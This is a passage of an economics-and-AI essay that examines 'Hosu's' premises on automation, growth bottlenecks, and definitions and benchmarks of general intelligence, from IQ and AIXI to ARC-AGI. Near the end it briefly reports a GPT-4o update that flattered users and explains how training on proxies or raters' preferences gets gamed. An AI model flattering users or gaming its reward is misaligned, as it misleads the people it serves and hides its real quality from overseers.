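Ten times as much labour now multiplies output by only 2.2. Even unlimited labour could multiply it by at most 2.5, because the term 0.4/*K* remains.

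The second formula also describes a research project that takes 100 days, 60 of them for thinking and 40 for waiting on experiments. If the researchers think ten times as fast, the project takes 46 days, so they can do 2.2 times as many projects. Even if they think infinitely fast, they still have to wait 40 days for the experiments.

Hosu mixes up total output and output per person when comparing 7 billion people with 70 billion. With capital unchanged, ten times as many people would each have 40% as much output as before under Cobb-Douglas and 22% under the second function. But if the extra workers were machines, the original 7 billion people could share 4 or 2.2 times as much output as before, minus the cost of hardware, electricity and maintenance.

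The extra labour would also reduce the value of an hour of work. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more hour adds to output. With ten times as much labour and the same capital, a $25 wage would fall to about $10 under Cobb-Douglas and $1.18 under the second function. A machine that cost $5 an hour to run would still be worth using under Cobb-Douglas, but under the second function firms would stop adding such machines once labour had grown about fourfold.

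A developer can profit, however, without multiplying the world's labour by ten. The 250,000 work-years in the first break-even example equal about 0.003% of a year's work by Hosu's 7.7 billion people, so adding them would barely change the average wage under either function. Wages in a single trade could fall much further if every copy did the same job. The third premise therefore supports a limit on how many machines could work at a profit, but it gives little reason to think the first ones would lose money.

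### Building more capital

The two functions differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can use more of one input in place of another. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to capital, firms use 1% more labour per unit of capital under Cobb-Douglas, but only 0.5% more under the second function. The true value depends on the type of work and on how long firms have to adjust. A mathematician can do a lot with a pencil, but a second driver adds little to a firm with one lorry. Over several years, firms can redesign a factory or buy more lorries.

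Both calculations so far assume that nobody builds more capital. The table keeps labour at 10 and lets capital grow.

| Capital | Output, Cobb-Douglas | Output, complementary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

If capital catches up with labour, the choice of function no longer matters. How quickly it catches up depends on investment. Suppose 8% of capital wears out each year and people always invest the same share of output, just enough at the start to replace what wears out. When labour rises tenfold under the second function, output jumps to 2.2 times its original level and investment rises with it. Capital then doubles in about 8 years and reaches five times its original level in about 26, when output is 7.1 times its original level.

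Hosu is therefore right about time in this example, because the full benefit takes decades to arrive, but the ceiling of 2.5 is only temporary. Machines that could build factories and power stations would shorten the wait. If the machines could only think, people would have to do the building, and physical labour would become the scarce input. Part of the bottleneck could be permanent, because nobody can make more land and some experiments can't be sped up.

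### What economic models conclude

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found that published estimates of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes one of the models near the top of that range. In this model, investment buys computation, more computation lets AI do more kinds of task, and "digital workers" then do those tasks alongside people and capital. The economy reinvests part of the extra output in AI. In the simulations, annual growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent average of about 3%, and investment in computing may exceed 10% of the world's output.

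GATE includes bottlenecks. Its default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, close to the 0.5 of the second production function. Yet *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. The table, calculated with the same elasticity, helps explain why. It shows how much the economy's effective labour supply can multiply if machines do some share of tasks in unlimited quantity and people do the rest.

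| Share of tasks that machines do | If people move to the remaining tasks | If nobody changes task |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

The ceiling rises steeply because each newly automated task removes a bottleneck and frees people to work on the remaining tasks. A sceptic who relies on bottlenecks has to say which tasks machines will never do and what share of the economy those tasks make up.

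Potlogea and Ho also tested a less favourable version of GATE, in which investors were uncertain how much AI could automate, developers captured only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers could not change tasks. With 40% of tasks automated, growth still reached 12% a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

GATE's developers called its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely to be correct. They also could not fully explain why actual AI investment in 2025 was so far below the $25 trillion the model found best. GATE assumes that AI without a body can replace human labour in every task, though in practice many tasks would need robots. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an optional fixed input, such as land or natural resources, that can slow growth further. The model is good evidence that ordinary bottlenecks between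 tasks need not prevent fast growth, but it provides little evidence about the physical bottlenecks Hosu describes.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run if computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computation. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, does not. The argument runs as follows:

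1. The supply of computation keeps growing, but the supply of people does not.
2. If only people did some bottleneck task, it would hold back everything else, so the economy eventually uses computers for every such task.
3. From then on, a person who does the same work as a computer adds exactly as much as the computation the person saves.

If computers do all kinds of work, the result is

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

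where *Q* is the economy's computation, *H* is the computation it would take to replace everyone's work, and *A* is the output from each unit. People and computers now add to each other instead of multiplying. When *Q* and *H* are equal, doubling *Q* raises output by 50%. When *Q* is 99 times *H*, doubling it raises output by 99%, so there is no ceiling like the 2.5 of the earlier example.

Wages in this economy depend on the cost of the computation that would replace the worker. If one H100 chip could replace an accountant, the accountant would earn the chip's rental price, which we assumed earlier to be $3 an hour. If it took 100 chips, the wage would be $300 an hour. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than it would cost to automate it. If computation and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages are at least as high as before such AI existed.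 But labour's share of income falls towards zero because computation keeps growing.

Hosu treated the wage as a fixed price that machines have to beat. In Restrepo's economy, the wage *w* adjusts until it equals the machine's running cost *c* wherever people and computers do the same work. That leaves no gap between the two to repay the cost of developing the machine, and most income goes to whoever owns the computers. The model takes both the invention and the growth of computation as given, so it does not address who would pay for that development.

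Restrepo also assumes much of what Hosu disputes. Restrepo treats *Q*, where necessary, as a bundle of computation and energy that also lets computers control machinery, and assumes that it can grow without bound. The limiting case is also far away. Restrepo cites a capacity of 10²¹ FLOP/s for all computers, based on a 2023 estimate, and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a brain. By those figures, the world's brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of its computers.

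### Software: more code than products

Software is a useful test because it needs almost no materials. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, so that the comparison group wouldn't include people who were using AI privately. The table shows developers' activity after they adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

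| Measure | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, which makes them stronger complements than the inputs in the second production function. They also found that the number of new apps rose moderately across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise.

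These results support Hosu's view of today's AI. An employer who pays for cheap code may get few extra products from it, so a low cost ratio for writing code overstates the saving on finished software. But the main bottleneck in the study is people reviewing code and preparing releases, which is intellectual work that a human-level machine could also do. This bottleneck is therefore a reason to want more minds.

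The flat use of new apps is harder for a machine to fix. Users may not have found the apps yet, or the apps may not be good enough, and the data fit either explanation. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable without attracting new customers.

### Science: more ideas than experiments

Hosu's argument about tools fits laboratory science better. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The researchers recruited participants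 through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and the figures are the scientists' own impressions.

A randomised trial had similar results. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes giving 400 social scientists access to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Over the next six months, they began 14% more data-based projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so some of the benefit may come later.

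The size of the bottleneck varies by field. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but biologists have to make a protein and test it in a living system. Another Anthropic study modelled the effect of AI automating every step of research except the physical ones. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that modelled output in computational fields rose up to 16-fold, compared with about twofold at AI's present abilities, while laboratory work held back biology and chemistry. In the 100-day project, a 16-fold gain would mean that thinking had taken up about 94 days.

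A backlog of hypotheses also shows only that more ideas of the same quality are worth little. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year and one in 20 is right. Another thousand such ideas would add nothing to its one discovery a year. If a machine could pick out better ideas, so that one in five was right, the laboratory would make four discoveries a year with the same equipment and staff. This is the LessWrong commenters' point about quality, and it weakens Hosu's comparison with a larger population of average people. But better judgement cannot make cells grow faster or shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

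## Definitions of general intelligence tested as targets

A machine that picks better ideas is worth more to a laboratory than one that produces many ordinary ones. Hosu's fourth premise is that developers cannot aim for such a machine, because nobody can define what would make it better. Researchers have in fact proposed many definitions of general intelligence. To guide engineering, a definition has to yield a score with three properties:

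1. It is affordable, meaning that someone can compute it at reasonable cost.
2. It is open-ended, meaning that it still ranks systems that are better than any person.
3. It is faithful, meaning that a higher score brings more of what developers and their customers wanted.

A developer who only wants to match ordinary people can do without an open-ended score.

### IQ tests

An IQ score is a rank. Test-makers give puzzles to a large sample of people and set the scale so the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. A score of 145 means about one person in 740 scores at least that high. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 8.2 billion people would score about 195. IQ is not an open-ended scale, because a score of 300 has no meaning on it.

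IQ is also a poor measure of general intelligence in machines. A short test can predict how well a person will learn a job because people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Many IQ tests include repeating a string of digits backwards. Someone who can manage nine digits probably reasons well too, but a trivial program can reverse a million digits and do nothing else. Hosu pointed out that algorithms had long outscored people on IQ tests, and imagined a "machine intelligence quotient" designed to stop machines from cheating.

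Hosu expected even that test to fail at high scores. Hosu argued that IQ works as a filter among people, since great scientists nearly always have a high IQ but the very highest scorers have often achieved little. Hosu would accept a rule that an intelligent algorithm should score at least 100, but not that a score of 500 proves superhuman intelligence. A commenter recalled reading that IQ keeps predicting success fairly far into the top of the range, but couldn't remember the source.

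Hosu is probably right that people would never agree on a list of the world's most intelligent people, but this matters less than Hosu suggests. Suppose one person scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in languages, and another scores 60 and 90. The weight given to each subject determines which of them is more intelligent, but a machine that scores 95 in both beats them under any weighting. Disagreement about weights is an obstacle only when a machine is better than people at some things and worse at others, as every system so far has been.

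### Universal intelligence

The best-known attempt at a definition that does not refer to people is by Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. The formula is

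Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which cannot exceed 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

The weights are based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a typical IQ question: what follows 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people answer 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for *k* = 5. Test-makers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

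For a toy example, suppose there are only two environments, both long games in which the agent presses "up" or "down". The "up" game rewards the agent whenever it presses up. The alternation game, adapted from Legg and Hutter, rewards the agent whenever it presses a different button from last time. Perfect play in either game earns a total reward of 1. If the shortest programs are 3 bits long for the "up" game and 5 bits for the alternation game, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32. The last column of the table gives the alternation game the shorter program instead, with 2 bits against 6 for the "up" game.

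| Agent | Reward, "up" game | Reward, alternation game | Score with 3 and 5 bits | Score with 6 and 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses up | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| Always alternates | 0.5 | 1 | 0.094 | 0.258 |
| Learns each game by trial and error | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.141 | 0.239 |

The learner wins with the first set of lengths, as one would hope. A specialist such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many.

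Nobody can compute the exact score, because it depends on finding the shortest program that produces each environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing whether any shorter one will eventually produce the same environment or run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will run forever. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) instead tested agents on a random sample of short programs. The agents they expected to be more intelligent scored higher. An approximate version is therefore practical, and it is also open-ended because the formula does not refer to human performance.

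A deeper problem is that program length depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, much as the length of a real program depends on the programming language. Switching machines changes *K* by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one to the other. This constant is harmless for many purposes, but here *K* is an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. In the last column of the table, the switch gives the top score to an agent that learns nothing.

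Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. They prove that if the reference machine gives this environment enough weight, the chosen policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, even if that policy is to do nothing. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar result from 2009 that for any single environment, some reference machine makes performance there determine almost the whole score.

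Leike and Hutter call these contrived machines unnatural, but they also report that nobody has found a satisfactory rule for picking a natural one. Legg and Veness hoped that any fairly simple machine would do. They noted that theirs was the first they tried, and it was also the only one, apart from minor variations.

Even with a natural machine, the score would not reflect what employers want. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a *K* above 100, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at 100 or below. An accountant's job, with its clients and tax rules, surely takes more than 1,000 bits to describe, which gives it a weight below 10⁻³⁰⁰. If a model learned accounting and nothing else changed, its score would change too little for any developer to detect. A defender can reply that an agent good at so many simple environments must be a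 strong general learner and could learn accounting too. That may be true, but the developer would need another test to find out.

### The dispute over AIXI

Hutter defined AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, before the measure itself existed. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, works out the expected reward of every possible plan, and takes the best next action. No computer can run AIXI, because it relies on the same incomputable weights as the measure.

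In the comments on Hosu's essay, one reader offered AIXI as the definition Hosu had said was missing, arguing that any agent, including a person, is intelligent only to the degree that it approximates AIXI. Hosu replied that a definition doesn't count if nobody can use it to build an intelligent agent. Hosu also objected that AIXI learns by exploring, which is free only in a thought experiment, since an interesting discovery in the real world might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Another commenter said that unless someone could build AIXI out of atoms, it would not show that general optimisation is possible, and added that AIXI, unlike people, cannot model itself.

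AIXI's defender answered that computing an integral exactly would also take infinite computing power, yet engineers routinely approximate integrals. Programs that approximate AIXI by random sampling already showed some intelligent behaviour, though the defender did not think they were a good route to human-level AI. The two sides gave up the argument without agreeing.

The defender is right that an incomputable ideal can be a useful definition. Legg and Hutter compare it to randomness: nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but the definition still makes sense, and finite tests catch many sequences that fail it. The comparison with integrals is weaker. An engineer who approximates an integral can work out how large the error might be, but how close an agent is to AIXI's ideal can depend on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI built for one machine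 can score almost the minimum on another. Hosu was therefore right that AIXI gives developers little to aim at, although incomputability is not the main reason.

### Learning efficiency and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge (priors), its practice (experience) and how different the new tasks are from what it has seen. He argues that researchers should not measure skill at all, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough priors or experience. Suppose two programs started with the same knowledge and now play chess equally well, but one has practised for 100 games and the other for 10 million. By this definition, the one that needed only 100 is more intelligent.

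*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's idea, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. Employers have a more practical reservation about the definition, because they pay for skill. A model that needed a million times as much reading as an accountant to learn the job would do badly by Chollet's definition, but the cost of that reading would be spread across its many copies. Efficient learning matters to an employer mainly when there is little to practise on, as with a client whose affairs are unlike anyone else's.

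The exact formula uses algorithmic information theory, the same branch of mathematics as *K*, so nobody can compute it either. Chollet's practical substitute is a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation describes all three versions in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. People take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second. To control for priors, the puzzles rely only on what the designers call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, and avoid language and cultural symbols. To control for experience, the designers give each puzzle its own rule and keep the official test set secret.

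ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit.

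The score does not penalize thinking between actions, so a system could spend $10,000 on every move without losing points. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore plots cost against score, on the grounds that solving problems with few resources is part of intelligence. The foundation had reason to worry about brute force, because the winner of its first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations.

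The cost of solving the older puzzles with AI has since come close to what people would charge. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 84.7% of ARC-AGI-1 at $0.17 per puzzle, or $0.20 per puzzle solved. A person paid $25 an hour costs $0.21 for 30 seconds of work. On ARC-AGI-2, the model solved 33.6% at $0.23 per puzzle, or $0.68 per puzzle solved, compared with about $2.08 for a person. However, people could solve many of the puzzles the model failed.

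### The latest ARC scores

In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. People could solve every game, although not every person solved all of them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that machines had reached the maximum score by December. The table gives scores with two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The provider's harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

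| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal also reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the year's ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the 2025 winner.

GPT-6 Astra scores higher with a harness that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next than it does under the standard setup. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, treats this gap as a reason for doubt, but both scores come from the same model, and people also remember their reasoning between moves. The higher score is probably the better guide to what the model can do, while the standard one is fairer for comparing companies. The gap shows that a definition of machine intelligence has to specify whether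 it applies to the model alone or to the model plus its software.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The run, which scored 99.9%, cost about $19,000. At $25 an hour, that would pay a person to play about 2,250 games for the maximum of about 20 minutes each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the planned number of games in the hundreds, so the model cost more than people would have, even though it used fewer actions. Within months, much cheaper systems were not far behind. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56% on another set of ARC-AGI-3 games in nine hours on a single GPU. Even at the H100's price of $3 an hour, that comes to $27.

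ARC-AGI is therefore affordable, but it isn't open-ended, because the score stops at 100%. So the foundation replaces each test once machines master it. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

It is harder to judge whether the scores are faithful. The foundation itself believes models had seen so many similar puzzles that scores on the first two versions overstated their ability to adapt. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that referred to the colours ARC uses for each number, although the prompt never mentioned them. On the day of the newer test's result, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the success impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks (Marcus 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*).

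### Matching a human profile

Another approach is to list the abilities people have and test for each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defined AGI as a system that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It took ten abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence and made each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
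|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores no longer describe the best models, but the profile is still useful. It is affordable, since it uses ordinary tests, and it shows developers which abilities are missing. The total is capped at 100, and GPT-5 already had the full 10 points for mathematics, so further progress there, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would not have raised its total.

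A total below 100 can also be misleading. A system with full marks except for a zero in storing memories would score 90, but it could never learn an employer's procedures. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give that system zero, which seems too low for something many firms would pay for. The right rule depends on the job, so psychology does not settle which one to use.

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies AI systems by performance and breadth separately. It grades both narrow and general systems as emerging, competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), expert (90th percentile), virtuoso (99th percentile) or superhuman (better than everyone). It places ChatGPT at the emerging level of general AI, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at the superhuman level of narrow AI. The scheme provides a good vocabulary,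 but it has no agreed set of tasks, and it puts every system better than the best person at the same level.

### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Of the definitions, this is the closest to the subject of Hosu's argument. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out that ARC scores do not show whether a system meets it. OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional work.

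The definition has a technical flaw, because automation changes what work is worth. Suppose machines take over work that earns 60% of all wages, and competition then cuts the price of that work to a tenth of what it was. If people and machines each do as much work as before, the machines' share of the total value falls from 60% to 13%. The machines would then fall below the threshold despite doing the same work. Valuing work at a fixed year's prices would solve this. It would also make the score fairly affordable to calculate, since governments already collect data on jobs and wages, though someone would have to test the machines on a large sample of those jobs.

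An economic measure need not have a ceiling, because even after machines do most work better than people, developers can still compare how much a customer would pay for the results, or how little they cost to produce. Such a measure tracks what buyers want almost by definition, but it leaves out whatever nobody pays for, and work whose results appear years later takes a long time to score.

### Two hard cases

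In the first half of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks, yet it scored poorly on the simple games in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the failure to the test's software. Once the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, its score tripled, and in one game it went from completing at most one level to completing all six. Some failures at ordinary tasks are therefore easy to fix.

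The table shows how each definition would classify a system in which the failure is real and lasting, and one that matches people at everything but costs a thousand times as much.

| Definition | Proves theorems, fails at ordinary tasks | Matches people at 1,000 times the price |
|---|---|---|
| IQ test | High score if the test is mostly abstract puzzles | Average human score |
| Universal intelligence | Low if it also fails in simple environments | Same as a person's, since computation is free |
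| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Depends on how much practice the theorems took | Human score, with the cost reported separately |
| Ten human abilities | Full marks for mathematics, few for the rest | 100 out of 100 |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Superhuman but narrow | Competent and general |
| Most economically valuable work | Fails | Falls just short, because it equals people without outperforming them |

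A developer could not use any of the definitions to decide whether to build either machine, because that depends on how the machine's cost compares with a person's for particular kinds of work. Mathematicians would buy the theorem-prover even though it fails most of the tests for generality. Almost nobody would buy the other machine, which matches people in every ability but would cost $25,000 an hour to replace someone paid $25 an hour. If prices kept falling at the rate Roodman found, it would cost the same as the person in a little under three years.

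### Is there a single thing to measure?

Every definition that produces a single number assumes general intelligence is one thing, or at least that one number can summarise it. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 LessWrong post, questions this. Psychologists call the common element in people's test results *g*, but the post argues that *g* only describes a correlation among human abilities, and that machines' abilities need not be correlated in the same way. People are not very general either, since they would be hopeless at predicting the behaviour of a complicated program chosen at random.

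The post gives an example with three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, each scored from 0 to 100. It assumes that a system's power is the product of its scores, which favours all-rounders, and that three designs take equal effort to build: (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5). Their power comes to 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised design is still the most powerful. This result depends on the assumption that breadth takes a lot of effort to build.

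A commenter replied that evolution is evidence against that assumption. People can become chemists or programmers, though evolution never produced a species specialised for either job, so a general ability that can specialise seems to be an efficient design. Another commenter suggested that the nearest thing to general intelligence might be an ability to acquire specialised skills, which is close to Chollet's definition. The post's author still thought general intelligence was possible, but perhaps much harder to build than people imagined.

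Researchers can now look for a common factor in machines. If one exists, models that do well on one test should do well on others. When every pair of *n* tests has correlation *r*, the largest common factor accounts for (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variation in scores. For ten tests, that is 46% if *r* is 0.4, about the usual level in people, and 82% if *r* is 0.8.

Two studies of language models got results near the higher figure. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed more than 1,200 models and found one factor that explained 85% of the variation. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that the largest factor explained about 80% in a different set of models. But *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic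 language modelling) fitted data from 29 models and 27 tasks better than one did.

A large common factor does not prove that models contain a general ability. Larger models are trained with more computation and more varied data, which would raise their scores on every test even if the skills were separate. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between a model's size and its score on the common factor. The samples also mix very weak models with strong ones, and many of the models are variants of the same few originals. Both tend to make the common factor look larger than it would among the few leading models that a customer might choose between.

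For a developer, why test scores rise together matters less than whether they will continue to. As long as the same investments raise most scores together, an average over many varied tests is a usable measure of progress, even if general intelligence is not a single thing. This measure is affordable, and developers can add harder tests when the old ones become too easy. But the correlation comes from models whose developers were trying to improve many abilities at once. If a developer trained a model for only one of the tests, a higher score on it would not show that the model had improved on the others.

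## What developers measure and optimise in practice

Hosu expected any test of intelligence to stop working once developers used it as a target. On this view, IQ is informative about people only because nobody has bred them for high scores. Generations of such breeding might produce someone with an IQ of 300 who couldn't hold a conversation or tie a shoelace. Developers who can't trust test scores have to judge a machine by what it achieves, and Hosu's fifth premise is that nobody can afford to do that.

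### The testing dilemma

Hosu considered testing machines on past data, in simulations and in the real world. Past data helps only where someone already knows the right answer. A program can learn to detect cancer from old scans because doctors later found out which patients had the disease, but it can't learn to cure cancer this way. If a patient died after one treatment, nobody can find out whether another would have worked.

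A simulation could answer such questions, but Hosu noted that the best molecular simulations of the time modelled one medium-sized gene for a few nanoseconds, on a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars. The alternative is real trials, which are slow and require someone to give money and materials to an unproven machine, perhaps to millions of them before one turns out to be exceptional.

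The longest reply on LessWrong granted that real tests cost money, but pointed out that this was already true of machine learning and had hardly slowed it down. The dilemma also leaves out problems whose answers nobody knows but anyone can check. For example, no past data contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a computer could verify a proof if someone found one.

Developers also don't need to give every candidate a full trial. Suppose a developer gives 1,024 versions of a system $100 each to spend, keeps the better half, doubles their budgets and repeats. Each round costs $102,400, so narrowing the field to one version takes ten rounds and about $1 million. The two versions in the last round get $51,200 each, and giving all 1,024 that much would cost about $52 million. The method works only if success in small trials predicts success in large ones, which is doubtful for jobs such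 as running a company.

### Whether progress needs a definition

Developers can train a model without a definition of intelligence if they have a number that takes little compute to calculate and usually rises when the model gets better. Such a number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about. Smiths similarly judged the heat of a furnace by its colour long before anyone could define temperature.

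Hosu's critic on LessWrong compared intelligence to the speed of an aeroplane. Speed is only a proxy for how long it takes to cross the Atlantic, because passengers also have to board and planes have to stop, but faster planes did shorten the journey. Speed worked as a proxy because engineers could not increase it in ways that made the rest of the trip much longer. Training a model on a proxy is riskier, because training will raise the proxy in any way it can, including ways that do nothing for the goal. Hosu's fourth premise is therefore too strict in requiring a definition of intelligence, but developers do need to know how each proxy goes wrong.

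### Predicting the next token

Pre-training uses the model's error in predicting text, the loss of the scaling laws. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The developer looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages over all *n* tokens:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

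If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, its loss is (0.69 + 2.30 + 0.22)/3, or about 1.07. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss, here 2.9, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as an even choice among 2.9 tokens. Researchers often call the loss "log-perplexity".

Training a model to predict text needs no labels, because the text itself contains the answers, and a huge range of abilities can lower the loss. For example, a model has to add up the items on an invoice to predict the total. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

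A model that predicts text well also predicts people's mistakes. If most writers repeat a false belief, predicting that belief lowers the model's loss. And a model that can continue a conversation between a client and an accountant won't necessarily be a helpful accountant.

### What people prefer

Developers address this partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Such comparisons are expensive. At $25 an hour and five minutes each, 100,000 of them cost about $208,000. Developers therefore train a second program, a reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

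1/(1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88%. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well.

People can recognise a clear or tactful answer even when they cannot write down a rule for one, and training a model on their preferences captures that judgement. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiments, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

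Training a model on people's ratings rewards it for whatever pleases the raters. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users. It later explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Raters also can't reward good answers they don't recognise. For example, someone who doesn't know tax law may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

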